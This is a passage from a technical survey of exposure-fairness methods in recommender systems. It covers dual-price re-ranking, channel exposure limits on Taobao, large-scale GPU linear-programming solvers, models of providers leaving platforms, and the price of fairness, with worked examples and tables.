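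The system turns the probabilities into a list by filling each slot with the remaining candidate that has the highest probability for it. This is fast, but a member with a 30% chance of first place may never get it, so actual exposure can differ from the program's solution.

Basu and colleagues tested the framework only in simulations, with 1,000 members in two groups. With 20 members in each set of results, one group had 71% of the benefit before any adjustment. Refreshing the stored prices every 50 rounds reduced this to 54%, and every 20 rounds to 52%, while solving the program afresh each time gave 53%. Stored prices therefore worked about as well as a full solution if refreshed often enough. Basu and colleagues also conclude that searchers were hardly affected, but they measured the ratio between two groups of searchers, which wouldn't change if both lost equally.

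### Sharing out a budget of bonuses

P-MMF, the re-ranking system from Xu and colleagues, updates one price per provider after every user. It puts a weight λ on the lowest exposure instead of setting a floor. In the derivation above, this replaces L with the variable t and adds λt to the objective, so the terms containing t are λt − t Σ_j p_j. The upper limit is finite only if the prices add up to λ, so λ is the total bonus to divide among the providers. In the six-user example, the prices for a floor of 1.5 add up to 0.5, which is the only weight at which that floor was optimal.

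For each user, P-MMF leaves out providers that have reached their exposure cap, ranks the remaining items by score and price, and shifts the budget towards providers that are behind. It blends each change with the previous one so a single unusual user doesn't move the prices much. An update took 17 to 18 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU) and 20 to 40 on an ordinary processor. The time hardly changed as the catalogue grew to 200,000 items, because the number of prices depends on the number of providers, not items.

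Xu and colleagues replayed logged data from Yelp, Steam and two Amazon categories as a stream of users. They scored each method on user preference plus the lowest exposure, with list lengths of 5, 10 and 20. P-MMF beat seven other methods in all 12 comparisons. Its lead over the best competitor was between 0.6% and 2.0% in 11 comparisons and 10.9% in the other. In seven comparisons the runner-up was a simple rule that adjusts scores according to how far a provider is ahead of the worst-off one, so keeping track of exposure seems to matter more than the exact form of the update.

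The published algorithm resets its prices to zero and its caps to full every 256 users. With lists of five, each period has 1,280 slots for the 1,024 brands in the Amazon beauty data, so each reset discards prices that have only just started to reflect the traffic. A live system would probably do better to keep them.

### Upper and lower limits on Taobao's homepage

The shopping app Taobao fills its homepage feed from several channels, such as ordinary products, videos, live streams and advertisements. A new channel may need a minimum share of the feed to get established, while an established one may need a maximum so that it doesn't crowd out the rest. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-channel Integrated Recommendation with Exposure Constraints*, describe the system that enforces these limits, which they call MIREC. (They are a different team from the one behind P-MMF.)

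A channel can't be at its upper and lower limits at once, so MIREC gives it a single dual variable, which can be positive or negative, instead of one for each limit. A positive value lowers the scores of a channel that is close to its maximum, and a negative value raises the scores of a channel that is behind its minimum. VolunteerMatch's penalty on opportunities that already have volunteers is similar to a positive value.

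Once a channel reaches its maximum, MIREC removes its items from the candidates, so the channel never exceeds that limit. It can still fall short of its minimum, by an amount that grows in proportion to √T. A separate controller periodically updates the prices using the exposure logs, while the ranking models select and order the items. The system handles 120,000 requests per second at peak and generally responds within 20 milliseconds.

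In a simulation of one day with more than a billion requests, four channels had minimum shares of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. These add up to 100%, so the only choice left was which users saw which channel, and where. MIREC missed the targets by no more than 0.67%, and users clicked on 6.56% of the items shown, compared with 5.54% when each channel had fixed positions. The difference in click rates overstates the effect of the prices, because MIREC also had a better model for predicting clicks than the other methods.

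Over two weeks of live traffic, MIREC raised clicks by 3.00%, the value of sales by 1.56% and the time users spent by 1.42%, compared with Taobao's previous system. Compared with fixed positions, the gains were 4.02%, 1.98% and 2.01%. (The second set comes from the table; the accompanying text repeats the first set for both comparisons.) The exposure of a channel with a low click rate also varied less from day to day. The previous system already guaranteed exposure through a feedback controller, so the test measured the benefit of meeting exposure limits more efficiently. The clicks lost to the limits can't be estimated from this test, since no group of users had a feed without them.

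### Catching up before the period ends

Recent work focuses more on meeting the target by a deadline. Rio, Soare and Amer-Yahia (2025), in *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation*, study systems that recommend sets of items that go together, such as a phone and its accessories. They track how far each group of producers is ahead of or behind its target share and require every group to be on schedule after each user. In the six-user example, a strict version of this rule can force the system to show B to u1, at a loss of 0.7, just because B is due to be shown. Rio and colleagues therefore start the allowed shortfall at twice its final value and shrink it over the period, so a platform that accepts 10% at the end would accept 20% at the beginning.

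The exact method solves an integer program for each user. It generally balanced quality and fairness best, but it is only practical for small problems. Even on those, it isn't optimal over the whole sequence, because it can't save a showing for a better-suited user who comes later. The fast method builds each set one item at a time, adding a bonus for groups that are behind on exposure. The weight on that bonus doubles when exposure is further off target than the platform tolerates, and halves when exposure is comfortably within the tolerance. The platform only has to choose the tolerance, which is easier to interpret than η or λ.

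Chinta, Tran and Katukuri (2026), in *FARE*, tested whether a neural network could learn a better adjustment rule. Their system, from JPMorganChase, gives each category of content a target share of the top position. A simple controller raises the scores of categories that are behind their targets, with larger adjustments when click predictions are uncertain and when little time remains. They compared this controller with two policies trained by reinforcement learning, through trial and error in a simulator.

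The simple controller came closer to the exposure targets than either learned policy. Of the two learned policies, one did better on synthetic data and the other on logs from the video app Kuaishou. These tests had at most ten categories and showed every category to every user, so only the order could change. We can't tell from them how any of the methods would perform with thousands of providers competing for a few slots.

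The larger adjustments are better justified by the data they produce, because showing an item with an uncertain prediction yields more useful data. Chinta and colleagues instead argue that departing from an uncertain prediction loses less. But if the predictions are right on average, the expected loss from moving a user is the gap between the two predictions, however uncertain they are.

Li, Hong and colleagues instead avoid live updates by training an add-on that corrects each user–item score. The platform then ranks by the corrected scores and has nothing to track. The correction can differ from user to user, though the linear program needs only one price per provider. The add-on can't respond if traffic changes after training, and it has to be retrained for a new exposure target.

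### Solving the whole program at once

Platforms can also solve the full program regularly and use its prices until the next run. *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this for tasks such as allocating emails and notifications, solving the program again daily, weekly or whenever a model changes. The GPU version of the software is at least ten times faster than earlier versions, which ran on clusters of CPUs.

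Classical solvers repeatedly solve large systems of equations, which takes too much memory at this scale. Newer solvers alternate between updating the allocations and updating the dual variables. Each round requires little more than multiplying a large sparse matrix by a vector, which GPUs do very well. LinkedIn's solver also splits the users among GPUs, which only have to exchange the dual variables, one for each constraint on an item. Adding users therefore increases computation but not communication.

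*Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (Rahmattalabi, Dexter and colleagues, 2026) tested LinkedIn's solver on synthetic problems with caps on what each item can receive. A floor is the same constraint with the signs reversed. With 100 million users, 10,000 items and a billion eligible pairs, the solver took 41 minutes on eight GPUs. On a problem half that size, it took 21 minutes, while D-PDLP, a general-purpose solver, took 4.5 seconds. D-PDLP ran out of memory on the largest problem. Some of the difference in speed arises because LinkedIn's solver always ran 60,000 rounds, while D-PDLP stopped once its answer was accurate enough.

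Rahmattalabi and colleagues write that the two solvers' objective values agree to four significant figures, but in their table the value from LinkedIn's solver is about 2.7% worse, which may partly reflect the ridge term. They keep that term because it limits how much the allocation can change between runs. Without it, a small change in the data can move a large part of a provider's audience overnight, even if the total number of matches hardly changes.

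Memory is also becoming less of a limit. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) presents ShardLP, a solver that keeps the problem spread over many GPUs from loading to output, so no single machine has to hold all of it.

| Problem | Variables | Hardware | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route through 100 million stars | 1.185 billion | 8 GPUs | 9.9 minutes |
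| Matching problem built from public data | 1.309 billion | 32 older GPUs | 62 minutes |
| Synthetic network flow | 13.604 billion | 76 GPUs in 29 machines | 32 minutes |

An earlier solver took 21 hours to solve the star problem on ordinary processors. The matching problem is the closest to slot allocation because each of its variables appears in two constraints on average, just as x_ij appears in one constraint for the user's slots and one for the provider's floor.

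Pairing 100 million users with 10,000 items gives a trillion possible pairs, far more than 13.6 billion variables. LinkedIn's test problem is small enough to solve because each user has only about ten eligible items on average. Solving the whole program at this scale therefore still depends on an earlier step that discards most pairs.

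## When providers leave without enough traffic

For a fixed set of providers, an exposure floor can't raise the number of matches, because adding a constraint can't improve on the best unconstrained allocation. But providers who get too little traffic may leave, and the users who liked them then have to settle for providers they like less. Spreading traffic now could therefore raise the total number of matches later.

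*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models provider departures over a series of periods. Every provider has a viability threshold, the amount of user engagement it needs in each period. A provider that falls short leaves the platform for good, while users always stay. The platform aims to maximize the average benefit to users over the long run, and its objective contains nothing about fairness to providers.

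### Six users, three providers and one departure

Their main example has six users with one slot each and three providers, here called X, Y and Z, who each need two users per period. (These are not the users and providers from the earlier tables.) Everyone sits at a point on a line, and a match is worth 2 minus the distance between user and provider. Two of the users are almost indifferent between two providers, with a gap that the paper leaves as a small number. With a gap of 0.2, and negative values counted as zero, the matches are worth:

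| User | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| u2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| u3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| u5 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| u6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If everyone sees their favourite, X gets three users, Y two and Z one. The total in the first period is 10.2, but Z is one user short and leaves. From then on u6 has nothing worth seeing, and the total is 8.2 in every period.

A better plan moves u5 from Y to Z. That leaves Y one user short, so the plan also moves u3 from X to Y. Every provider then has two users and stays, and the total is 9.8 in every period. After two periods, this plan is ahead by 19.6 to 18.4. The two redirected users lose 0.2 each, and u6 keeps a match worth 2.

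The total depends on which users the platform redirects. Sending u3 straight to Z also keeps all three providers, but Z is worth nothing to u3, so the total is only 9.1.

### A yes-or-no decision for each provider

To find the best plan in general, the platform has to decide which providers to keep as well as who sees them. Let ν_j be provider j's threshold, and let y_j be 1 if the platform keeps provider j and 0 if it doesn't. With one slot per user, and w_ij now standing for the value of a match, the program is:

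Maximise Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_ij, subject to

Σ_j x_ij = 1 for every user i

x_ij ≤ y_j for every user i and provider j

Σ_i x_ij ≥ ν_j y_j for every provider j

x_ij ≥ 0, and y_j is either 0 or 1

If y_j is 0, the second constraint keeps provider j out of every list. If y_j is 1, the third constraint requires provider j's exposure to be at least its threshold. Each provider therefore gets either no traffic or enough to stay, so no showings are wasted on providers who will leave anyway. Because it combines yes-or-no variables with continuous ones, this is a mixed-integer program.

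The program covers only one period, but repeating its solution is the best long-run policy. Providers in this model only leave, so under any policy the set of providers eventually stops shrinking. After that, every allocation satisfies the program's constraints, so none can beat its solution. In the example, showing everyone their favourite gains 0.4 in the first period, but the effect of that gain on the long-run average shrinks to zero. The argument relies on each kind of request arriving exactly as often as expected in every period, which is roughly true for large audiences and less so for small ones.

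### Why the program is hard to solve

Once the platform has chosen which providers to keep, it only has to solve the basic linear program with a minimum amount of traffic for each one. Choosing them is the hard part, because 50 providers allow about a quadrillion combinations.

Mladenov and colleagues compare the problem to facility location, in which a company decides which warehouses to open and then serves each customer from an open one. Providers correspond to warehouses, and the traffic a provider needs corresponds to the cost of opening one. If the traffic thresholds are zero, the platform can keep every provider and show each user their favourite. Mladenov and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that the problem is NP-hard because this special case is ordinary facility location.

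The conclusion still holds, because the thresholds themselves make the problem hard. Suppose every provider appeals to exactly three users and needs three users to stay. To give everyone a provider they like, the platform must find providers whose audiences cover all the users without overlapping. This is an NP-hard version of the exact cover problem.

Mladenov and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can always find a plan worth at least 1/e of the best one, or about 37%. The guarantee is weak for any particular case. In the six-user example, it ensures only 3.6 out of a possible 9.8, less than half of what the favourites rule gets after Z has left. But the favourites rule has no guarantee. If two users prefer different providers and each provider needs both users, showing each user their favourite drives both providers away after one period.

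The proof relies on diminishing returns. In the example, adding Z to a platform that has only X raises the best total from 5.1 to 8.0, a gain of 2.9. If the platform already has Y as well, adding Z raises the total from 8.2 to 9.8, a gain of 1.6, because Y already serves u5 well. Known algorithms have guarantees for problems with this property, which is called submodularity. Huttenlocher and colleagues prove almost the same guarantee for platforms that give each user several slots.

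In their experiments, Mladenov and colleagues use a faster method without this guarantee. They let each y_j take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear program, and then round the result. For the six users, this relaxed program gives whole numbers without rounding and reaches the best total of 9.8. In other cases, its total can be much higher than any real plan can achieve. Suppose there are three users and three providers who each need two users. Each pair of users likes a different provider, and each good match is worth 1. The relaxed program sets every y_j to 1/2, shows each user their two favourites half the time, and gets a total of 3. But three users can keep only one provider, so the best real total is 2. Still, in preliminary tests the rounded plans were at least as good as those from adding providers one at a time, and took less time to compute.

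### What the simulations found

The first simulations used invented data, with 50 providers, about 4,500 users and one slot per user. Every provider needed 80 users per period, so keeping all of them would take almost 90% of the slots. A match was worth minus the distance between what the user wanted and what the provider offered, which makes zero the best possible score. In the "skewed" version, popular topics had most of the users, while niche topics had fewer but more loyal ones. These are averages over five runs of ten periods:

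| Data | Method | Average welfare | Surviving providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Favourites | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Even | Program with rounding | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Skewed | Favourites | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Skewed | Program with rounding | −3.40 | 42.0 |

On the skewed data, the program reduced the average distance between users and what they saw by 40%.

The gap in surviving providers was wider when each user had four slots. With about 900 users and a threshold of 9 showings, keeping all 50 providers required only about an eighth of all showings, yet the favourites rule kept 11.8 on average. The program kept 34.2, and its welfare was 31% higher. When a user's later recommendations counted for much less than the first, the program kept 47.2, because the platform could use those later slots to support providers at little loss to users.

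Mladenov and colleagues also ran the model on film ratings from MovieLens and on Twitter follower data from 2010. The program again kept more providers and gave users higher average utility than the favourites rule. Most providers in these tests would have left under any recommendation policy. For example, with 1,000 users, one slot each and a threshold of 10, at most 100 of the 250 films could stay.

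A policy that spread traffic without regard to the thresholds did worse than the favourites rule on the invented data. It picked providers at random, with better matches more likely to be picked. The result is plausible because giving every provider a little traffic can leave many just below their thresholds.

All of these simulations assume that providers leave when they get too little traffic. They show how much a platform could gain if that is true, but they are not evidence that it is.

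### Supporting only the providers users need

A fixed floor guarantees every provider some exposure, whether or not users benefit. Mladenov and colleagues instead support a provider only if keeping it raises the total benefit to users, and let the others leave.

In the three-creator example from *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, creators tend to leave if they get less than 10% of the 210 showings, or 21. Without a floor, Creator 2 gets only the ten users in the small group and Creator 3 gets nobody, so both are almost certain to leave. After they leave, the total falls from 189 to 180 if Creator 1 is worth nothing to the small group.

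A floor of 21 for every creator brings Creators 2 and 3 up to that level, but the total is only 164.6, lower than if both left. The yes-or-no program keeps Creator 2 and drops Creator 3, for a total of 183.5, because Creator 2 is the small group's only good match and few users would be much worse off without Creator 3.

This protection is much narrower than an equal floor. If two providers are nearly identical and there is only enough traffic for one, the program drops one of them, and the choice may be almost arbitrary. Small providers survive if some users have no good substitute for them, but being small does not protect them by itself.

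Adding up benefits across users can also justify a larger loss for one user in exchange for small gains for others. Mladenov and colleagues give an example in which a provider needs ten users to stay but is the favourite of only nine, who each get a tiny benefit from it. The program redirects a tenth user to keep the provider. That user loses eight times the tiny benefit, but the nine others together gain nine times it, so the total rises by one tiny benefit.

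### Thresholds in practice

The platform has to know each provider's threshold, and a small error can change the decision. In the three-creator example, the chance of staying rises smoothly with exposure and is only 50% at 21 showings. Creator 2 would need 31 showings for a 99% chance, and the total would then be 178.5, less than the 180 the platform gets without Creator 2.

Mladenov and colleagues suggest raising the thresholds a little to allow for fluctuations in traffic, but the margin uses up slots. In the six-user example, the thresholds add up to exactly six, so a single absent user makes a provider leave. Raising each threshold from two to three leaves enough slots for only two providers, and the total drops back to 8.2.

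A provider may also have a reason to exaggerate how much traffic it needs. If X says it needs three users, the platform can no longer keep every provider. The best plan is then to drop Z and give X the third user, so X gains traffic by exaggerating. If Z does the same, the program drops Z. The providers whose departure would hurt users most therefore have the strongest bargaining position.

Real providers may also respond gradually. *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (2021) uses simulations in which a provider's satisfaction rises steadily with the feedback it gets. Moving traffic from one provider to another gains nothing overall if satisfaction rises at the same constant rate for everyone, so it helps only if some providers respond more strongly than others. According to the paper, maximising providers' total satisfaction may not keep as many of them as possible.

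*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models creators who choose how much effort to put in, so more exposure leads to better content. The platform earns money from advertising and can motivate creators by showing their work to people who don't quite want to see it. The best policy has an "attention cliff": creators below a certain ability get no exposure, and those just above it get a substantial amount. The yes-or-no program has the same all-or-nothing pattern, although creators in this model have no viability threshold. The ability cutoff is higher for niche categories because their audiences are small, and a whole category can disappear.

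The model by Mladenov and colleagues leaves out newcomers, which could bias the result in either direction. If new providers keep arriving, one may replace Z and serve u6, so losing Z matters less. But newcomers have no track record, and a platform that reserves its slots for established providers may never find out how good they are. In *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), promising newcomers who expect little early exposure put in less effort from the start.

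### When users leave too

Huttenlocher and colleagues extend the model to users who leave when recommendations are too far from their tastes. One of their examples has two creators who each need three users, and six users with one slot each. Matches are worth between 0 and 1, and a user leaves after seeing a match worth less than 0.5.

Two users like only the first creator, and three like only the second. A sixth user likes both but prefers the second (0.87 against 0.5). Showing everyone their favourite creator gives a total value of 5.87 in the first period, but the first creator gets one user too few and leaves. Its two fans are then shown the second creator, which has no value to them, so they leave too. The total stays at 3.87 from then on. Showing the sixth user the first creator instead keeps everyone on the platform and gives a total of 5.5 in every period.

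One departure can also cause others. In another example, creators and users alternate along a curve, and each user sees the two nearest creators. The creator at one end has too few users and leaves. The user next to it then runs out of acceptable creators and leaves too, so the next creator has too few users. This continues until only two users and two creators remain, however many there were at first, although some plan would have kept them all. New users arriving slowly usually don't stop this, because they would have to arrive near the creator who is about to leave.

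When both users and creators can leave, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total unless P = NP. The proof turns a network into a platform where each point is a creator and each link is a user who accepts only the two creators at its ends. If a creator stays only when it gets all of its linked users, two neighbouring creators can't both stay, because they need the same user. Finding the most valuable platform then means finding the largest set of points with no links between them, which is very hard even to approximate.

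This is a worst case, and real audiences are rarely arranged this way. Huttenlocher and colleagues propose a method that starts with the creator who has the fewest potential users, tries to find that creator enough of them, and then moves on to the next. The method isn't guaranteed to work well, but in simulations with six creators it did well in many of the cases where the favourites rule did badly.

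### Does extra exposure keep small providers active?

The best evidence comes from Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users and 10 million creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for 200 suitable viewers for each new video. It favours people who will probably like or comment, since creators can see those reactions but not how long someone watched. The system controls 2% of all exposure.

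They divided both users and creators into groups and showed users only videos by creators in their own group, because in an ordinary test boosted creators can take viewers from the creators they are compared with. The number of creators posting each day rose gradually over 21 days, ending 2.9% higher than in the comparison group. Watch time and the number of daily users did not fall. The comparison group already had a system that favoured new videos with few views, so the effect of supporting new videos at all may be larger.

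Other experiments found that creators' responses vary widely. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, analyses a 2022 test in which an Asian video platform gave extra exposure to small creators, those with fewer than 1,000 followers. The boosted group had more than 480,000 members, according to CUHK Business School's *Small video content creators may be mightier than they look*. They got 266% more exposure than the control group but posted only 5.9% more videos, and the increase was larger among those who were already more popular.

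In *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) report similar results from a Twitter experiment with 4.9 million users, some of whose tweets the platform showed more often for two weeks. Each additional like, reply or retweet led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. For the most responsive 1%, the increase was more than two minutes. A platform that wants to keep providers active would therefore gain more by finding and boosting the responsive ones than by boosting everyone equally, which, as Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, would leave the ranking unchanged.

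These experiments measured how much people posted or used the platform, not whether they left for good, and none looked for a threshold. Many providers may do less instead of leaving. Hu and colleagues cite research by Foerderer and colleagues (2023) in which other creators' output fell by 17% to 20% after a star left, mainly because they posted less rather than quit.

The argument for spreading traffic also depends on users being worse off when providers leave. Hu and colleagues tested this by removing half of small creators' videos from the pool of candidates for 4.5 million viewers. Average watch time rose by 0.33%, although it fell among the most active viewers, who value variety more. So for the average viewer on this platform, small creators' videos had been displacing slightly more engaging ones.

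## How many matches an exposure guarantee costs

Even a platform that expects spreading traffic to pay off later usually gives up some matches today. The price of fairness expresses this loss as a share of the most the platform could achieve:

price of fairness = (best total − best total under the fairness rule) / best total

In the six-user example, the price of equal traffic is 0.7 / 4.4, or 16%.

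*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) introduced the measure for any problem in which one decision maker divides scarce resources among several parties. One motivating case was air traffic, where researchers had long known how to compute flight schedules that minimise the total cost of delays. Hardly anyone used these schedules, apparently because they would have left some airlines worse off.

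### The worst case

Bertsimas and colleagues asked how much total payoff can be lost to fairness when we know only the number of parties. In a recommender, the parties are the providers, and each provider's payoff is its expected number of matches.

They studied two rules. Max-min fairness takes the matches each provider would get if every user saw it, and gives all providers the largest equal fraction of that potential. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the providers' matches. (Despite the name, it doesn't set exposure in proportion to relevance.) If all n providers have the same potential, the price is at most:

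1 − 4n / (n + 1)² for max-min fairness

1 − (2√n − 1) / n for proportional fairness

| Providers | Highest price, proportional | Highest price, max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 99.96% |

The limits are reassuring for two parties, but a platform with 10,000 providers learns almost nothing from them.

Some problems reach the max-min limit exactly, so it isn't just the result of a loose proof. Bertsimas and colleagues use a communication network as their example, and a small recommender can have the same structure. Suppose three users have one slot each. Providers P, Q and R each match with certainty with a different user and never with the other two. Providers S and T each have a one-third chance of matching with any user. Each provider could get at most one match. Showing every user their favourite yields three matches.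 To equalise matches, S and T need a full slot each, while P, Q and R need only a third of a slot each. Each provider then gets a third of a match, for a total of 1.67, a loss of 44.4%. Splitting the slots equally would yield 2.2 matches, a loss of 27%. Equalising matches loses more because it gives most of the slots to S and T, which produce the fewest matches per slot.

The proportional limit is exact only when n is a perfect square. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the exact limit for other values of n, lowering it for two parties from 8.6% to 6.7%. It also covers providers with unequal potential, as is normal on a platform. The worst-case loss grows as the potentials move apart, and is largest when one provider has a large potential and all the others have very little. Suppose one provider could get 100 matches, 99 others could get one each, and they all compete for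 the same users. Max-min fairness gives everyone 1% of their potential, so the total falls from 100 to about 2.

The loss is much smaller in most real cases. In the six-user example, A, B and C would get 4.4, 2.2 and 1.4 matches if every user saw them. The largest fraction of these potentials that all three can reach together is 49%, which gives 3.92 matches, a loss of 11%. The general max-min formula from Bertsimas and colleagues allows a loss of up to 55% for these potentials. Proportional fairness has a better worst case than max-min fairness, but it loses more here, yielding 3.73 matches, a loss of 15%.

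All these limits assume that the platform can use lotteries or split its resources finely. Bertsimas and colleagues give a two-party example without this assumption. Either one party gets everything, worth 1, or they share and each gets almost nothing. Without lotteries, the fair choice is to share, which loses close to 100% of the total value. A coin toss would give each party an expected 0.5 with no loss in total value.

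With exposure floors, the share of matches lost has a much more useful limit that doesn't depend on the number of providers. Suppose each provider is guaranteed a fraction γ of an equal share of the slots. The platform could meet this floor by showing each user their favourites with probability 1 − γ and a random selection of providers otherwise. This keeps at least a fraction 1 − γ of the matches, and the best plan does at least as well. A floor at 10% of an equal share therefore never loses more than 10% of matches, provided the platform can show any provider to any user. The loss comes close to 10% only in extreme cases, such as when there are 1,000 providers and all users want the same one.

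Each increase of the same size in the floor loses at least as many matches as the one before, so guaranteeing a fraction γ of an equal share also loses at most γ times as many matches as full equality. In the six-user example, guaranteeing half of an equal share can lose at most 8% of matches, and it actually loses 4.5%.

### Why the price rises when users agree

Within these limits, the price of fairness depends mostly on how similar users' tastes are. Greenwood and colleagues make this precise, but they define the price as the fall in the worst-off user's score under the full guarantee, rather than the fall in total matches. Their program maximises that user's score, measured relative to the user's favourite item, while guaranteeing every item a fraction γ of the highest achievable minimum item score. An item's score is its expected matches as a fraction of its potential, as in max-min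 fairness.

Their earlier example with two items shows the two extremes. Suppose each user's match probability is 0.9 with the item they prefer and 0.1 with the other. If half of the users prefer each item, the full guarantee doesn't reduce matches. If all users prefer the same item, the guarantee requires showing them the less preferred item half of the time, which lowers each user's expected matches from 0.9 to 0.5, a 44% loss.

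With identical users, an item's score is its share of the showings, because dividing by potential cancels out the item's appeal. The rule then amounts to equal exposure. With diverse users, an item can reach a high score with few showings if those go to the users who like it most.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the price rises steadily between these extremes. Their theorem covers any number of items and two groups of users with exactly opposite preferences. The price is lowest when the groups are equally large, and it rises as one group comes to dominate. Applying their definitions to the example with two items gives these figures:

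| Share of users in the larger group | Lowest item score under the full guarantee | Fall in the worst-off user's score | Matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.87 | 6% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.76 | 19% | 16% |
| 90% | 0.66 | 29% | 26% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 44% | 44% |

As users become more alike, they lose more and the items get less in return. The smaller group loses nothing in this example because its favourite item is the one that needs more showings.

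The proof relies on the earlier sparsity result, which means that with two groups, some optimal solution shows at most one item to both. If we line the items up from one group's favourite to the other's, each group is shown the items from its own end, and the two ranges meet. When one group grows, its range has to extend further towards the items it dislikes.

When two groups of users are the same size, an exposure guarantee loses fewer matches, but not necessarily none. For example, suppose four items have match probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one group and the reverse for the other. Neither group likes the two middle items best, so the guarantee requires showing each group its second choice 57% of the time, which loses 19% of matches. Opposite tastes prevent this loss only for items that some users like best, and a large catalogue has many items that no user likes best.

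Greenwood and colleagues conclude that platforms should apply a guarantee to the whole population rather than to each sub-market. In the example with two items and two equal groups, a guarantee across all users loses no matches. If the platform applied it within each group, every user would see the wrong item half the time, and the platform would lose 44% of its matches. A streaming service would make this mistake if it set exposure floors separately for each genre's listeners.

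### The test on research papers

Greenwood and colleagues tested the theory with their recommender for arXiv preprints. They learned authors' interests from 139,308 computer science papers posted before 2020 and recommended papers posted in 2020. They measured a paper's value to an author by comparing its text with the most similar of the author's earlier papers. In each run, they drew 500 random authors and 200 random papers, showed each author one paper, and solved the program at 50 levels of the guarantee. They averaged the results over ten runs.

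The worst-off author lost little until the guarantee reached about 90% of its maximum, after which the loss rose steeply. To test the effect of diverse preferences, the researchers also sorted all 20,512 authors into 41 clusters by interest and ran the program on one cluster at a time. The loss was higher within clusters than among random authors, as the theorem predicts. The researchers report that diverse preferences also reduced the loss under other definitions of fairness.

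The loss probably rises steeply at the end because the program has so little choice there. Few allocations reach the highest possible minimum, and any of them may require showing some author a paper of no interest. A guarantee at 90% of that minimum allows many more allocations, so the program can usually find one that avoids this. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, platforms should avoid the last tenth of the guarantee, where the loss is large and each item gains little.

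The low loss before that point is encouraging, but the setup may understate it. The scores measure how similar texts are, not how likely an author is to read a paper. They predicted whether authors later cited a paper, but explained only about 9% of the variation. If people read only papers very close to their own work, a small drop in similarity could mean a large drop in readers. The candidates were also only 200 random papers from all of computer science, so even an author's best match may be only loosely related to their work, and replacing it would then lose little. With all 14,307 papers from 2020 as candidates, each author's best match would be much closer, and the loss from a substitute could be larger.

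### Longer lists: two studies that disagree

The theory and the arXiv test cover users who see one item each. Most platforms show several, and two follow-up studies of longer lists reached opposite conclusions.

*A Reproducibility Study of “User-Item Fairness Tradeoffs in Recommendations”* (Honig, Oey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the arXiv test and confirmed its results. It also added a second dataset, Amazon book reviews, and allowed several recommendations per user. The price of item fairness fell as the number of recommendations rose.

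Seputis and colleagues found that the loss in user utility rose with the length of the recommendation list. They used film ratings from MovieLens, Amazon reviews and a simulated market, with lists of one, five and ten items. With one slot per user, the average user lost almost no utility at any level of the guarantee. With ten slots, the full guarantee reduced average utility by 15 to 25%, depending on the dataset. They conclude that the "free fairness" of the earlier work disappears once users see several items.

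They explain that the loss adds up over the list because every slot after the first holds a less relevant item. But later slots hold less relevant items even without a guarantee. The loss from the guarantee depends on how it changes the relevance of the items in those slots, which it can raise or lower.

In the six-user example, longer lists reduce the price of equal traffic:

| Slots per user | Best total | Total with equal traffic | Price |
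|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 16% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 14% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0% |

Equal traffic can lose more matches as each user gets more slots. Consider the earlier case of three users whose favourites are P, Q and R, each with a match probability of 0.8, where the second and third users also have a probability of 0.4 with P. With one slot each, equal traffic loses no matches. With two slots each, the best total is 3.2 expected matches, with all three users seeing P. Equal traffic allows P only two of the six slots, so one user loses P and the total falls to 2.8, a loss of 12.5%. The loss rises because the users have different first choices, but the second and third users share a second choice, P, which is also the first user's favourite. With three slots each, the loss returns to zero because everyone sees all three providers, but this is irrelevant for a large catalogue.

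So the effect of list length depends on whether users' tastes converge further down their lists. This could plausibly happen with films, since people with very different favourites may have the same well-known films among their next choices. Neither study's reported results include a direct measure of this agreement.

The studies also measured different things:

| | Greenwood and colleagues | Seputis and colleagues |
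|---|---|---|
| Whose loss | the worst-off user | the average user |
| What the guarantee counts | expected matches, as a fraction of the item's potential | number of showings |
| What users get | a lottery over items | fixed lists, each item in or out |

Honig and colleagues started from the first of these setups but had to make some choices of their own to extend it to several items. The first two differences can widen the gap between the studies. A longer list can help the worst-off user in particular, because one poor item no longer ruins everything that user sees. A guarantee that counts matches is easy to meet for a niche provider with a few keen fans, but one that counts showings requires as many slots for that provider as for any other.

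The third difference may matter most, because with fixed lists the guarantee itself changes with the length of the list. Seputis and colleagues set the floor as a fraction of the highest minimum number of showings. The following figures are simple arithmetic, not results from their paper, and they assume that the test used every user and producer in each dataset:

| Dataset | Slots per user | Highest possible floor | Share of all slots it uses |
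|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (943 users, 1,680 films) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| | 10 | 5 | 89% |
| Amazon (10,000 users, 10,000 producers) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| | 10 | 10 | 100% |

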